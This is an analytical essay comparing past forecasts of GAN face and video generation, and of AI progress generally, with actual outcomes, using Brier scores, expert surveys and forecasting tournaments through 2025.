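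Jack Clark, an outside observer, was more impressed than ProGAN's designers. He wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* on 30 October 2017 that some hand-picked ProGAN faces already looked indistinguishable from photographs on an initial inspection. He considered it "certain" that bad actors would use GANs to make images for fake news, but he gave no date. Misuse did follow, and a report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described the first publicly documented uses of deepfakes (realistic fake media made with AI) for fraud and extortion. These cases support Clark's general concern about misuse better than his specific prediction about fake news.

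The closest thing to a dated forecast by a GAN researcher is about video. The Economist (2017) pressed Goodfellow for an estimate and reported on 1 July 2017 that he suggested very plausible YouTube fakes might be possible within three years, or by July 2020. Others it consulted thought it might take longer, but they all agreed that it would happen.

He was about right. According to *Deepfakes Go Mainstream*, a review of 2019, most deepfakes had been pixelated and hard to make two years earlier but had since become slick. In August 2020, Liu, Huang and colleagues wrote in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis* that GANs had made high-resolution photorealistic videos possible. "Very plausible" is too loose a standard to tell whether he was a few months early or late.

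The same article shows that people already knew progress was rapid. It reported that error rates in classifying photographs had fallen from 25% to a few percent in five years, and that people expected image generation to improve similarly. It also mentioned that Mike Tyka, an artist at Google, had already generated faces 768 pixels wide. Three months later, ProGAN's faces were 1,024 pixels wide, an increase of only a third, though they may have looked surprisingly good.

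*The Future of Forgeries (2017)* excerpts an article with a less precise forecast from the same month, that it might take only five or ten years before forgeries could fool at least some kinds of forensic analysis. Three years later, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring judged that software detectors were not robust enough for real use. The forecast proved too cautious only if automatic detectors count as forensic analysis.

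### Brundage's scored forecasts

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage scored the probabilistic forecasts he had published in January 2017, a practice that was rare at the time.

He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. These were his forecasts for 2017:

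| Forecast | Probability | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Much more efficient learning of Atari games | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| Superhuman play of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
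| Superhuman performance in Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Impressive transfer of learning between tasks | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| A top-three StarCraft program that uses deep learning | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human defeats the Go program AlphaGo | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.00 |

None of Brundage's forecasts for 2017 concerned images, although ProGAN appeared that year. He reported a score of 0.22, slightly better than guessing, but his published calculation includes a twelfth forecast that he had decided not to count. Without it, the score is 0.21.

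His best forecasts extended trends on a graph. These were three forecasts of median and mean Atari scores, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100% is a professional game tester's score. They have a Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the other eight, which relied more on general impressions and the opinions of a few optimistic experts. Three forecasts are a small sample, especially since two of them concern the same number.

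The accuracy of the forecasts also depended on computing power. The system that reached a median of 434% used far more of it than earlier systems, while the best comparable system reached 223%. Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari-playing AI who helped Brundage judge the results, thought that all three forecasts would have failed if every system had used the same amount of computing power. Their Brier score would then have been 0.45, much worse than guessing.

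In the one set of scored forecasts from this period, Brundage made four errors, and in each he overestimated progress. He warned against reading too much into this, because some of his forecasts had no upper limit, so even extremely fast progress couldn't have proved them too low.

### A bet on political deepfakes

In June 2018 a group of researchers bet on whether a deepfake video of a political candidate would get more than 2 million views by the end of the year before anyone debunked it. According to *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal (2018)*, those who bet yes stood to win Manhattan cocktails, and those who bet no, tiki drinks. Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018) names the Yale law researcher Rebecca Crootof among those who bet yes.

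No such video seems to have appeared in time. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* reported that the most notable misleading video around the US midterms showed the journalist Jim Acosta with his arm movements sped up. It was made with ordinary editing.

The bet shows that some informed people expected deepfakes to have an effect sooner than they did, while others correctly expected that they wouldn't. It is a poor test of image quality, because a convincing deepfake could have existed without 2 million people watching it. The Acosta video also shows that political deception didn't require a deepfake.

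### BigGAN and the trend

Brock and colleagues opened their 2018 abstract by calling generating varied, high-resolution images from complex datasets "an elusive goal". In the same abstract, they reported an Inception Score more than three times the previous best. The remark can be evidence that the problem had been hard, but it isn't a forecast, because they wrote it after getting the result.

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of ImageNet scores for 2018, but Brundage's method can show roughly what the trend would have predicted. The best Inception Score without truncation rose from 36.8 in February 2018 to 52.5 in May, or about 5.2 points a month. Four more months of growth would have brought it to about 73 in September at the same number of points a month, or about 84 at the same percentage rate. BigGAN scored 98.8, which was 15 to 25 points above the trend.

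Two earlier scores are a very weak basis for a trend, and much of BigGAN's lead over the projections came from using more computing power. With batches twice the size of SAGAN's, the older design scored 58.8, below both projections. Even larger batches and wider layers supplied most of the remaining gain. To predict BigGAN's score, a forecaster would have had to predict how much computing power someone would use, as with Brundage's Atari scores.

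### Odena's open questions in 2019

BigGAN and StyleGAN had both appeared by April 2019. Odena (2019) wrote in *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks* that practical improvements were arriving "almost too quickly to keep up with", but thought that current image benchmarks seemed "somewhat saturated".

BigGAN left a lot of room for improvement, and the best FID on ImageNet at 256 pixels fell by 43% within about two years. The impression that little room remained is understandable, because BigGAN's Inception Score with truncation matched that of real photographs.

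Odena also asked whether other kinds of generator might make GANs unnecessary. The two main rivals he considered were autoregressive models, which typically draw an image one pixel at a time, and flow models, which turn random numbers into an image through a series of reversible steps. Training the flow model Glow to generate faces 256 pixels wide had taken two weeks on 40 processors. Training ProGAN to generate faces with 16 times as many pixels had taken four days on eight processors. Glow therefore used about 17 times as much processor time, and Odena suspected that flow models were inherently less efficient than GANs.

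He didn't mention diffusion models, which beat BigGAN-deep 25 months later. Goodfellow's tutorial had contained a hint of this approach. In it, Goodfellow described a new system, PPGN, that had "dramatically improved" the variety of high-resolution ImageNet pictures. PPGN made an image through many small changes, guided by a network that had learned to remove noise. But it also needed a GAN loss to produce good images, so in 2016 it looked as much like a success for GANs as an early sign that they would be replaced.

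Odena's one explicit prediction was that GANs would eventually do as well on other continuous data, such as sound, as they had on images. He was less sure about text. He set no deadline for the prediction about continuous data, so it can't yet have failed.

### Goodfellow's recollections

In two later interviews, Goodfellow recalled what had surprised him. By then he already knew how successful GANs had been.

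In The Batch's *GAN Special Issue!* (2020), Ian Goodfellow said that many of the 2014 proposals had come true, and that the one large category he had not anticipated was translation between kinds of image. CycleGAN, for example, can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without training on matching pairs. This matches his 2016 tutorial, which gave image translation as an example of the "unanticipated uses" that people find for generative models. A network that turns sketches into photographs is technically a GAN with extra information, which was the first proposal of 2014, so he and his colleagues had foreseen the technique but not this use for it.

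The first faces did not surprise him much either, because they were small, centred and grey, and simple older methods could already produce similar ones. The first colour images from CIFAR-10 impressed him more. They looked terrible, but in a new way that excited him.

In his 2025 interview with Bauman, Goodfellow recalled telling his girlfriend, while he was writing the 2014 paper, that GANs would be bigger than Maxout, his most successful earlier work. He expected them to be "the flavor of the year" and was surprised that they stayed popular for at least five years. He also remembered that fakes good enough to reduce a discriminator to guessing had seemed theoretical to most people in 2014. No written statement from 2014 confirms these expectations, but if his memory is accurate, GANs stayed popular longer than he expected and probably produced more realistic images than other people expected.

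### How far the record supports the claim

These are the main statements about generated images and video, along with Goodfellow's hope for text. The recollections are not included:

| Who | When | Expectation | What happened | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | June 2014 | Four new uses of GANs | Working versions of each, some limited | Up to 3 years | Met |
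| Goodfellow and colleagues | June 2014 | More efficient training | Better methods, but large GANs still collapsed | 4 years | Partly met |
| Goodfellow, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* | December 2016 | Better designs fix many structural faults | Attention helped, but so did scale, and faults remained | 17–21 months | Partly met |
| Goodfellow, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* | December 2016 | GANs could succeed with text | Other methods came to dominate | – | Missed |
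| Goodfellow, in The Economist | July 2017 | Very plausible fake videos within 3 years | Slick deepfakes by the end of 2019 | About 2.5–3 years | Met |
| Others, in The Economist | July 2017 | Such videos might take longer | As above | About 2.5–3 years | Exceeded |
| *The Future of Forgeries* | July 2017 | 5–10 years to fool some forensic analysis | Detectors unreliable by 2020 | 3 years | Arguably exceeded |
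| Karras and colleagues | By February 2018 | Convincing realism may be within reach | Ordinary viewers at chance on StyleGAN2 faces | About 2 years | Met |
| Karras and colleagues | By February 2018 | A long way to true photorealism | As above for faces, longer for other subjects | About 2 years for faces | Arguably exceeded for faces |
| Clark | October 2017 | Misuse of GAN images in fake news | Deepfakes used for fraud and extortion | No deadline | Broadly met |
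| Those who bet on yes | June 2018 | A widely seen political deepfake within 6 months | None seems to have qualified | – | Missed |
| Odena | April 2019 | Benchmarks "somewhat saturated" | Best ImageNet FID fell by 43% | About 2 years | Exceeded |

Progress arguably exceeded four of these twelve expectations, but each of the four has a weakness. The Economist's other sources gave no number of years. The forecast about forensic analysis didn't specify which kind. Karras and colleagues qualified their caution in the same paragraph, and Odena was describing the benchmarks of 2019, not predicting their future. Of the other eight expectations, six were right or partly right and two were too optimistic.

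The table leaves out some of the most important developments because nobody seems to have predicted them publicly. They include StyleGAN's control over separate scales of an image, the size of BigGAN's improvement, and the switch to diffusion. Before 2019, nobody appears to have published a forecast of what FID or Inception Score a GAN would reach by a given date, or what share of viewers it would fool by then. We therefore can't calculate how far GANs outran expectations the way Brundage could calculate his own errors.

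Researchers were repeatedly surprised in the sense that they failed to foresee many developments. There is much less evidence that they expected slow progress and were wrong. Those who made no forecasts didn't necessarily have low expectations, and The Economist found in 2017 that people expected rapid improvement.

The record may also understate how surprised researchers were, because nearly everyone in it worked on GANs or followed them closely, and such people were probably more optimistic than most. Goodfellow recalls that fellow students doubted in 2014 that anyone could train two networks at once, but his memory is the only source for their doubts, and they left no dated predictions. If someone had asked ordinary machine-learning researchers in 2016 when generated faces would pass for photographs, most might have expected it to happen much later than it did.

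## What the face-progress chart can show about the pace of AI

Few dated forecasts of GAN progress exist, so people who want to show how fast AI improves have often used pictures instead. On 15 January 2019 Goodfellow posted a row of five generated faces on Twitter with the caption "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation". The row starts with a small, crude grey face and ends with a colour portrait that looks like a photograph. Mathpix's introduction *Generative Adversarial Networks* reproduces the post's links to the five source papers.

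Four of the faces come from the original GAN, DCGAN, ProGAN and StyleGAN. The remaining one comes from CoGAN, which Liu and Tuzel introduced in *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016). They designed it to make matching pairs of images, such as one person with and without glasses, without seeing any such pairs in training. They weren't trying to make better faces than DCGAN.

| Date | System | Training faces | Width in pixels | Main aim |
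|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | First GAN | Toronto Face Database, grey | Small | Introduce the method |
| November 2015 | DCGAN | Faces cropped from web photographs | 64 | Stable training with convolution |
| June 2016 | CoGAN | CelebA | 128 | Matching pairs of images |
| October 2017 | ProGAN | CelebA-HQ | 1,024 | High resolution |
| December 2018 | StyleGAN | FFHQ | 1,024 | Control at each scale |

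### How the row spread

The first four faces had already appeared together in February 2018 in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a 26-author report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. The report printed them soon after a graph showing that the best image classification systems had improved from about 70% to 98% correct in roughly five years. It called the progress in image generation "even more striking" and said synthetic images were now "nearly indistinguishable from photographs". SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site, reproduced the faces as "an amazing progression" and told readers that a fake was nearly impossible to spot.

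That was premature for full-size faces, since a year later screened viewers could still recognise most faces from StyleGAN, ProGAN's successor, as generated. Printing the faces small, in a row across a page, hides many of the flaws that made them recognisable.

The comparison soon became a standard illustration. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) used a version from the lecture materials of Sebastian Nowozin, who helped develop the R1 penalty. Adrian Colyer, who summarised computer science papers on his blog, opened his March 2019 account of Brock and colleagues' BigGAN with Goodfellow's row and a similar one for ImageNet. He called the rate of progress "stunning", but because BigGAN combined known techniques, he suspected that GANs were near the top of an S-curve, where improvement slows until someone finds a new approach. He added that he could well be wrong. GANs did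 keep improving, but diffusion, a different method, overtook them on ImageNet two years later.

### Gradual or sudden progress

Goodfellow made no claim about the rest of AI in his caption, but others connected GANs to a long-running dispute over whether very powerful AI will arrive through steady improvement or a sudden leap. In late 2019, a defender of the gradual view offered GAN faces as an example of progress that was both continuous and fast. The defender counted progress as continuous if it roughly followed what people would have expected from past trends and no single project jumped far ahead of the others. GANs went from poor grey faces to nearly photorealistic ones in under five years, but each paper made small improvements on the last and used more computing power.

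The step from ProGAN to StyleGAN fits this description well. StyleGAN kept ProGAN's discriminator, and most of its gain in FID came from tuning. The step from CoGAN to ProGAN looks more like a leap, because the faces became eight times as wide. But the artist Mike Tyka had already made 768-pixel faces, and if Goodfellow had included one of them in the chart, the progress would have looked smoother.

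Five pictures are too few to distinguish steady progress from leaps. The gaps between the papers are 17, 7, 16 and 14 months, and the row doesn't show what happened in between. The choice of measure matters too. Suppose a face passes for a photograph only if ten features, such as the teeth and the hairline, all look right, and that each has the same independent chance p of looking right. The chance that the whole face passes is

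$$P = p^{10}$$

As p rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the share of faces that pass goes from 0.6% to 3%, 11%, 35% and 90%. Someone counting convincing faces would see very little progress for a long time and then a leap, even though scores for the features would rise steadily.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sudden change, has made a related objection to the gradual view, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises. Progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot, even if it didn't at the time. This is a good objection to using the face row as evidence that progress was predictable. Goodfellow chose the five papers after he knew where they led, and nobody in June 2016 had an obvious reason to treat a paper about image pairs as the third point on a trend in realism.

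Readers of the 2019 argument raised AlphaGo as a counterexample. In January 2016, DeepMind announced that this Go program had beaten the professional player Fan Hui, and people at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had expected such a result to take another decade. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the misuse report, thought this exaggerated the surprise. Nobody had polled experts rigorously, and in 2015 the game researcher Michael Bowling had told him that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was wrong by only one year. Progress later slowed, so the same calculation would probably have given a later date a year before AlphaGo's victory, but progress sped up again in the final weeks.

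The defender of the gradual view accepted that AlphaGo probably was a leap, and guessed that DeepMind had simply spent far more on Go than anyone else. Such gaps in spending should be smaller for economically useful systems, because more companies compete to build them. One reader replied that the same gap could occur in general-purpose AI if only a few groups were seriously trying to build it and one had much more money, but considered this implausible. By this explanation, GANs improved gradually because many groups were building on each other's published work, so the face row is a reasonable model for fields with open competition but a poor one for a field in which a single well-funded team works alone.

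Another reader objected that face generation became a popular goal only in 2014. New goals tend to bring fast early progress because researchers find easy improvements that nobody had cared about before. The number of GAN papers also grew from a few to thousands a year. Researchers have pursued general intelligence for much longer, so they may have fewer easy improvements left. The defender replied that GANs were only meant to show that continuous progress can be fast, not that AI as a whole will progress in this way. The row can support that claim, but it can't support a forecast for another field without some reason to think that field is at a similar stage.

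*Visualizing the deep learning revolution* (Ngo, 2023) used image generation to help argue that AI had advanced dramatically in many areas, mostly because engineers scaled up simple algorithms, and that most experts had failed to foresee it. Scale explains much of BigGAN's improvement on ImageNet, but much less of the last step in the face row, from ProGAN to StyleGAN. StyleGAN was hardly larger than ProGAN, and its final run took less than twice as much processor time. GAN researchers also published too few dated predictions to show that most of them had expected slower progress.

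### What one picture per paper leaves out

Some of the visible change in the row comes from the training photographs, since a generator trained on cleaner photographs makes cleaner faces even if the method hasn't improved. The 2014 face is grey because the Toronto Face Database is grey; Goodfellow and colleagues made colour pictures of other subjects in the same paper. They printed random samples, "not cherry-picked", and showed some beside the nearest training photograph. Radford and colleagues searched the web for the names of about 10,000 people and kept whatever faces a detector found at high enough resolution. Liu and Tuzel used CelebA, which has large variations in pose and cluttered backgrounds. For CelebA-HQ, Nvidia's researchers aligned and sharpened the CelebA photographs and kept only the best.

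A single face also can't show how varied or consistently good a generator's images are. A generator that had collapsed to producing one excellent portrait could supply a good picture for the row, and so could one that produced a good face only once in twenty attempts. Comparing the methods would require random samples from each, with the models trained on the same data and the images shown at the same size.

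The chart also shows only faces, which were among the easiest subjects for a GAN, and Odena noted in 2019 that images were "clearly the easiest domain" for the method. BigGAN, from the autumn of 2018, still generated poor images of crowds, and GANs never became the main method for generating text.

Areas where progress stalled rarely produce a popular chart. If the rates of progress in 20 research areas follow a bell curve, the fastest will typically be almost two standard deviations above the average. Someone who charts only the fastest will overestimate the pace of the field even if every picture is accurate. Brundage and colleagues warned about this in the report that printed the four faces. They wrote that much of robotics had changed far less over the previous decade, and that a task often attracts many researchers because it is tractable. They suggested looking for tasks with plentiful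 examples, quick signals of progress or little need for common sense, and face generation had all three advantages.

### An extrapolation from the summer of 2017

A forecaster in the summer of 2017 could not have extrapolated a quality score along the row of faces, because its first three papers shared no realism score and FID had only just appeared. Goodfellow and colleagues had estimated how likely unseen images were under their model, while Liu and Tuzel had measured how many pixels matched in generated pairs of digits. The simplest measure available for the colour faces was their width in pixels.

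Width doubled from 64 pixels in November 2015 to 128 in June 2016, seven months later. If it kept doubling at that rate, the width t months after November 2015 would be

$$w(t) = 64 \times 2^{t/7}$$

ProGAN appeared at t = 23, for which the formula gives 64 × 2^(23/7) ≈ 624 pixels. A more cautious forecaster might have assumed that width would grow by the same number of pixels each month, which gives 64 + 64 × 23/7 ≈ 274. The same calculations for StyleGAN use t = 37:

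| Assumption | Forecast for October 2017 | Actual | Forecast for December 2018 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of pixels each month | 274 | 1,024 | 402 | 1,024 |
| Same doubling time | 624 | 1,024 | 2,497 | 1,024 |

The doubling forecast was 39% too low for ProGAN, but the trend would have reached 1,024 pixels in March 2018, only five months later. By December 2018, 14 months after ProGAN, the same trend predicted 2.4 times the actual width. A forecaster who had updated the trend at the end of 2017 to include ProGAN would have done even worse. Width had grown eightfold in the 16 months between CoGAN and ProGAN, and at that rate faces would have been about 6,300 pixels wide by December 2018, six times the actual width.

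The trend failed because image width stopped tracking what researchers were trying to improve. StyleGAN's training photographs were 1,024 pixels wide, and Nvidia's researchers worked on realism and control instead of making the pictures larger. Width had always been a rough measure of quality, and the Nvidia team found that StyleGAN2's early 1,024-pixel faces were in effect sharpened 512-pixel ones. ProGAN's FID on CelebA-HQ would have been a better starting point for a forecast, but one score isn't enough to estimate a rate of improvement.

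This example extrapolates from only two points, and different points would have given a different error. Adding Tyka's 768-pixel faces, for instance, would have led a forecaster to expect larger images from ProGAN. The calculation still shows that a forecaster using simple extrapolation could have anticipated very large faces by early 2018, but not how convincing they would look.

### What surveys of experts got right

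Surveys avoid some of the problems of the face row because researchers choose the questions before anyone knows which areas will do well. In a 2016 survey, 352 machine-learning researchers answered questions about future AI milestones. For each task, some of them estimated the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible for a leading laboratory. Levermore (2023) compared the median answers for 32 tasks with what AI could do by February 2023, in a post for AI Impacts, the research project that published the survey's results.

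He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). The score would have been 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to come 1.5 times sooner. Shuffling their forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31, so they also had some idea of which tasks would come first.

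The total hides large errors in opposite directions. Levermore counted forecasts within 5.5 years of the survey, to allow for the year a laboratory might need to build a feasible system. The 32 tasks divide as follows:

| Forecast within 5.5 years | Judged feasible by February 2023 | Judged not yet feasible |
|---|---|---|
| At least a 50% chance | Grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists, answering factual questions, winning at poker | StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry |
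| Less than a 50% chance | Making video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no known answer, explaining its own play in a game | 18 other tasks |

Every task that came late was a game or a job for a robot, while most that came early involved language or code. Of the 32 tasks, the closest to GAN research was making video from a photograph. The median researcher gave it a 10% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within ten, by 2026. By Levermore's count, it arrived before then. This is some evidence that machine-learning researchers in general underestimated image and video generation, though it is only one task.

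Levermore's verdicts involved judgement, and he thought between 7 and 15 of the tasks might have been feasible. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted DeepMind's Agent57 as having met the survey's Atari milestone in March 2020, but Levermore still marked beating professionals at all Atari games as not done in 2023.

The two analyses also derived different forecasts from the same survey. Levermore took the median answers of people who had given a number of years for each probability. Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and combined the curves:

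| Milestone | Even-odds date, Levermore | Even-odds date, Zhang and colleagues | When it happened, according to Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at poker | 2019 | Mid-2021 | July 2019 |
| Winning at Atari games | 2026 | Late 2033 | March 2020 |

The researchers' forecast for poker was accurate to within months by Levermore's method, but two years too slow by the other. The wording of a question also affects the answer. Researchers who were asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song gave a median answer of ten years. Others, who were asked how likely this was to happen within ten years, gave a median probability of only 27.5%.

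Zhang and colleagues also collected forecasts from 296 researchers in a new survey in late 2019. These respondents gave the Atari milestone a 50% chance of being met by 2024, but Agent57 came only five or six months after the survey. Across all the milestones, however, neither group of researchers had underestimated progress by the start of 2022. The 2016 respondents' answers implied that about 3.9 milestones would be met by then, and two were. The 2019 respondents' answers implied about 1.7, and one was met. With so few events, neither difference was statistically significant.

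Researchers surveyed in 2019 expected 13 of 18 milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had. The date by which they gave AI an even chance of writing a New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. They also expected AI to do well in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, about 29 years sooner.

The 2016 forecasts for mathematics, unlike those for games and robotics, now look much too late. In Levermore's table, the 2016 researchers gave even odds of AI winning the Putnam by 2051 and of it generating and proving theorems worthy of top journals by 2066. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. That was 26 years before the even-odds date for the Putnam, although the Olympiad is a different contest, for school students.

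### Forecasts scored in 2025 and 2026

A tournament held in 2022 shows a similar mixture of errors. It brought together 169 people, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both groups underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

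| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median specialist expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million. A general habit of underestimating technology therefore doesn't explain their errors.

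Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Even the median of all their forecasts didn't beat the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't occur. Still, the result supports checking an expert's forecast of AI against a simple extrapolation, provided that the measure, unlike the width of generated faces, is likely to keep its meaning.

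Ngo had observed that people who correctly foresaw rapid AI progress often also warned of existential risk. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. This gives little reason to trust one side's view of the distant future because of its short-term record. It doesn't refute Ngo, though, since the accuracy scores also covered energy and weapons.

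Forecasters have done better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a joint analysis of a public survey, says that people constantly call AI progress fast but seldom say how fast, or whether anyone predicted it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. On one benchmark, respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, and the best actual score was 81%.

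The AI Futures Project also scored AI 2027, its own detailed scenario of very rapid progress, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the group's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph it had published, which contained an error. Progress on this measure was therefore either on schedule or a third slower than forecast, depending on which of the two forecasts is used.
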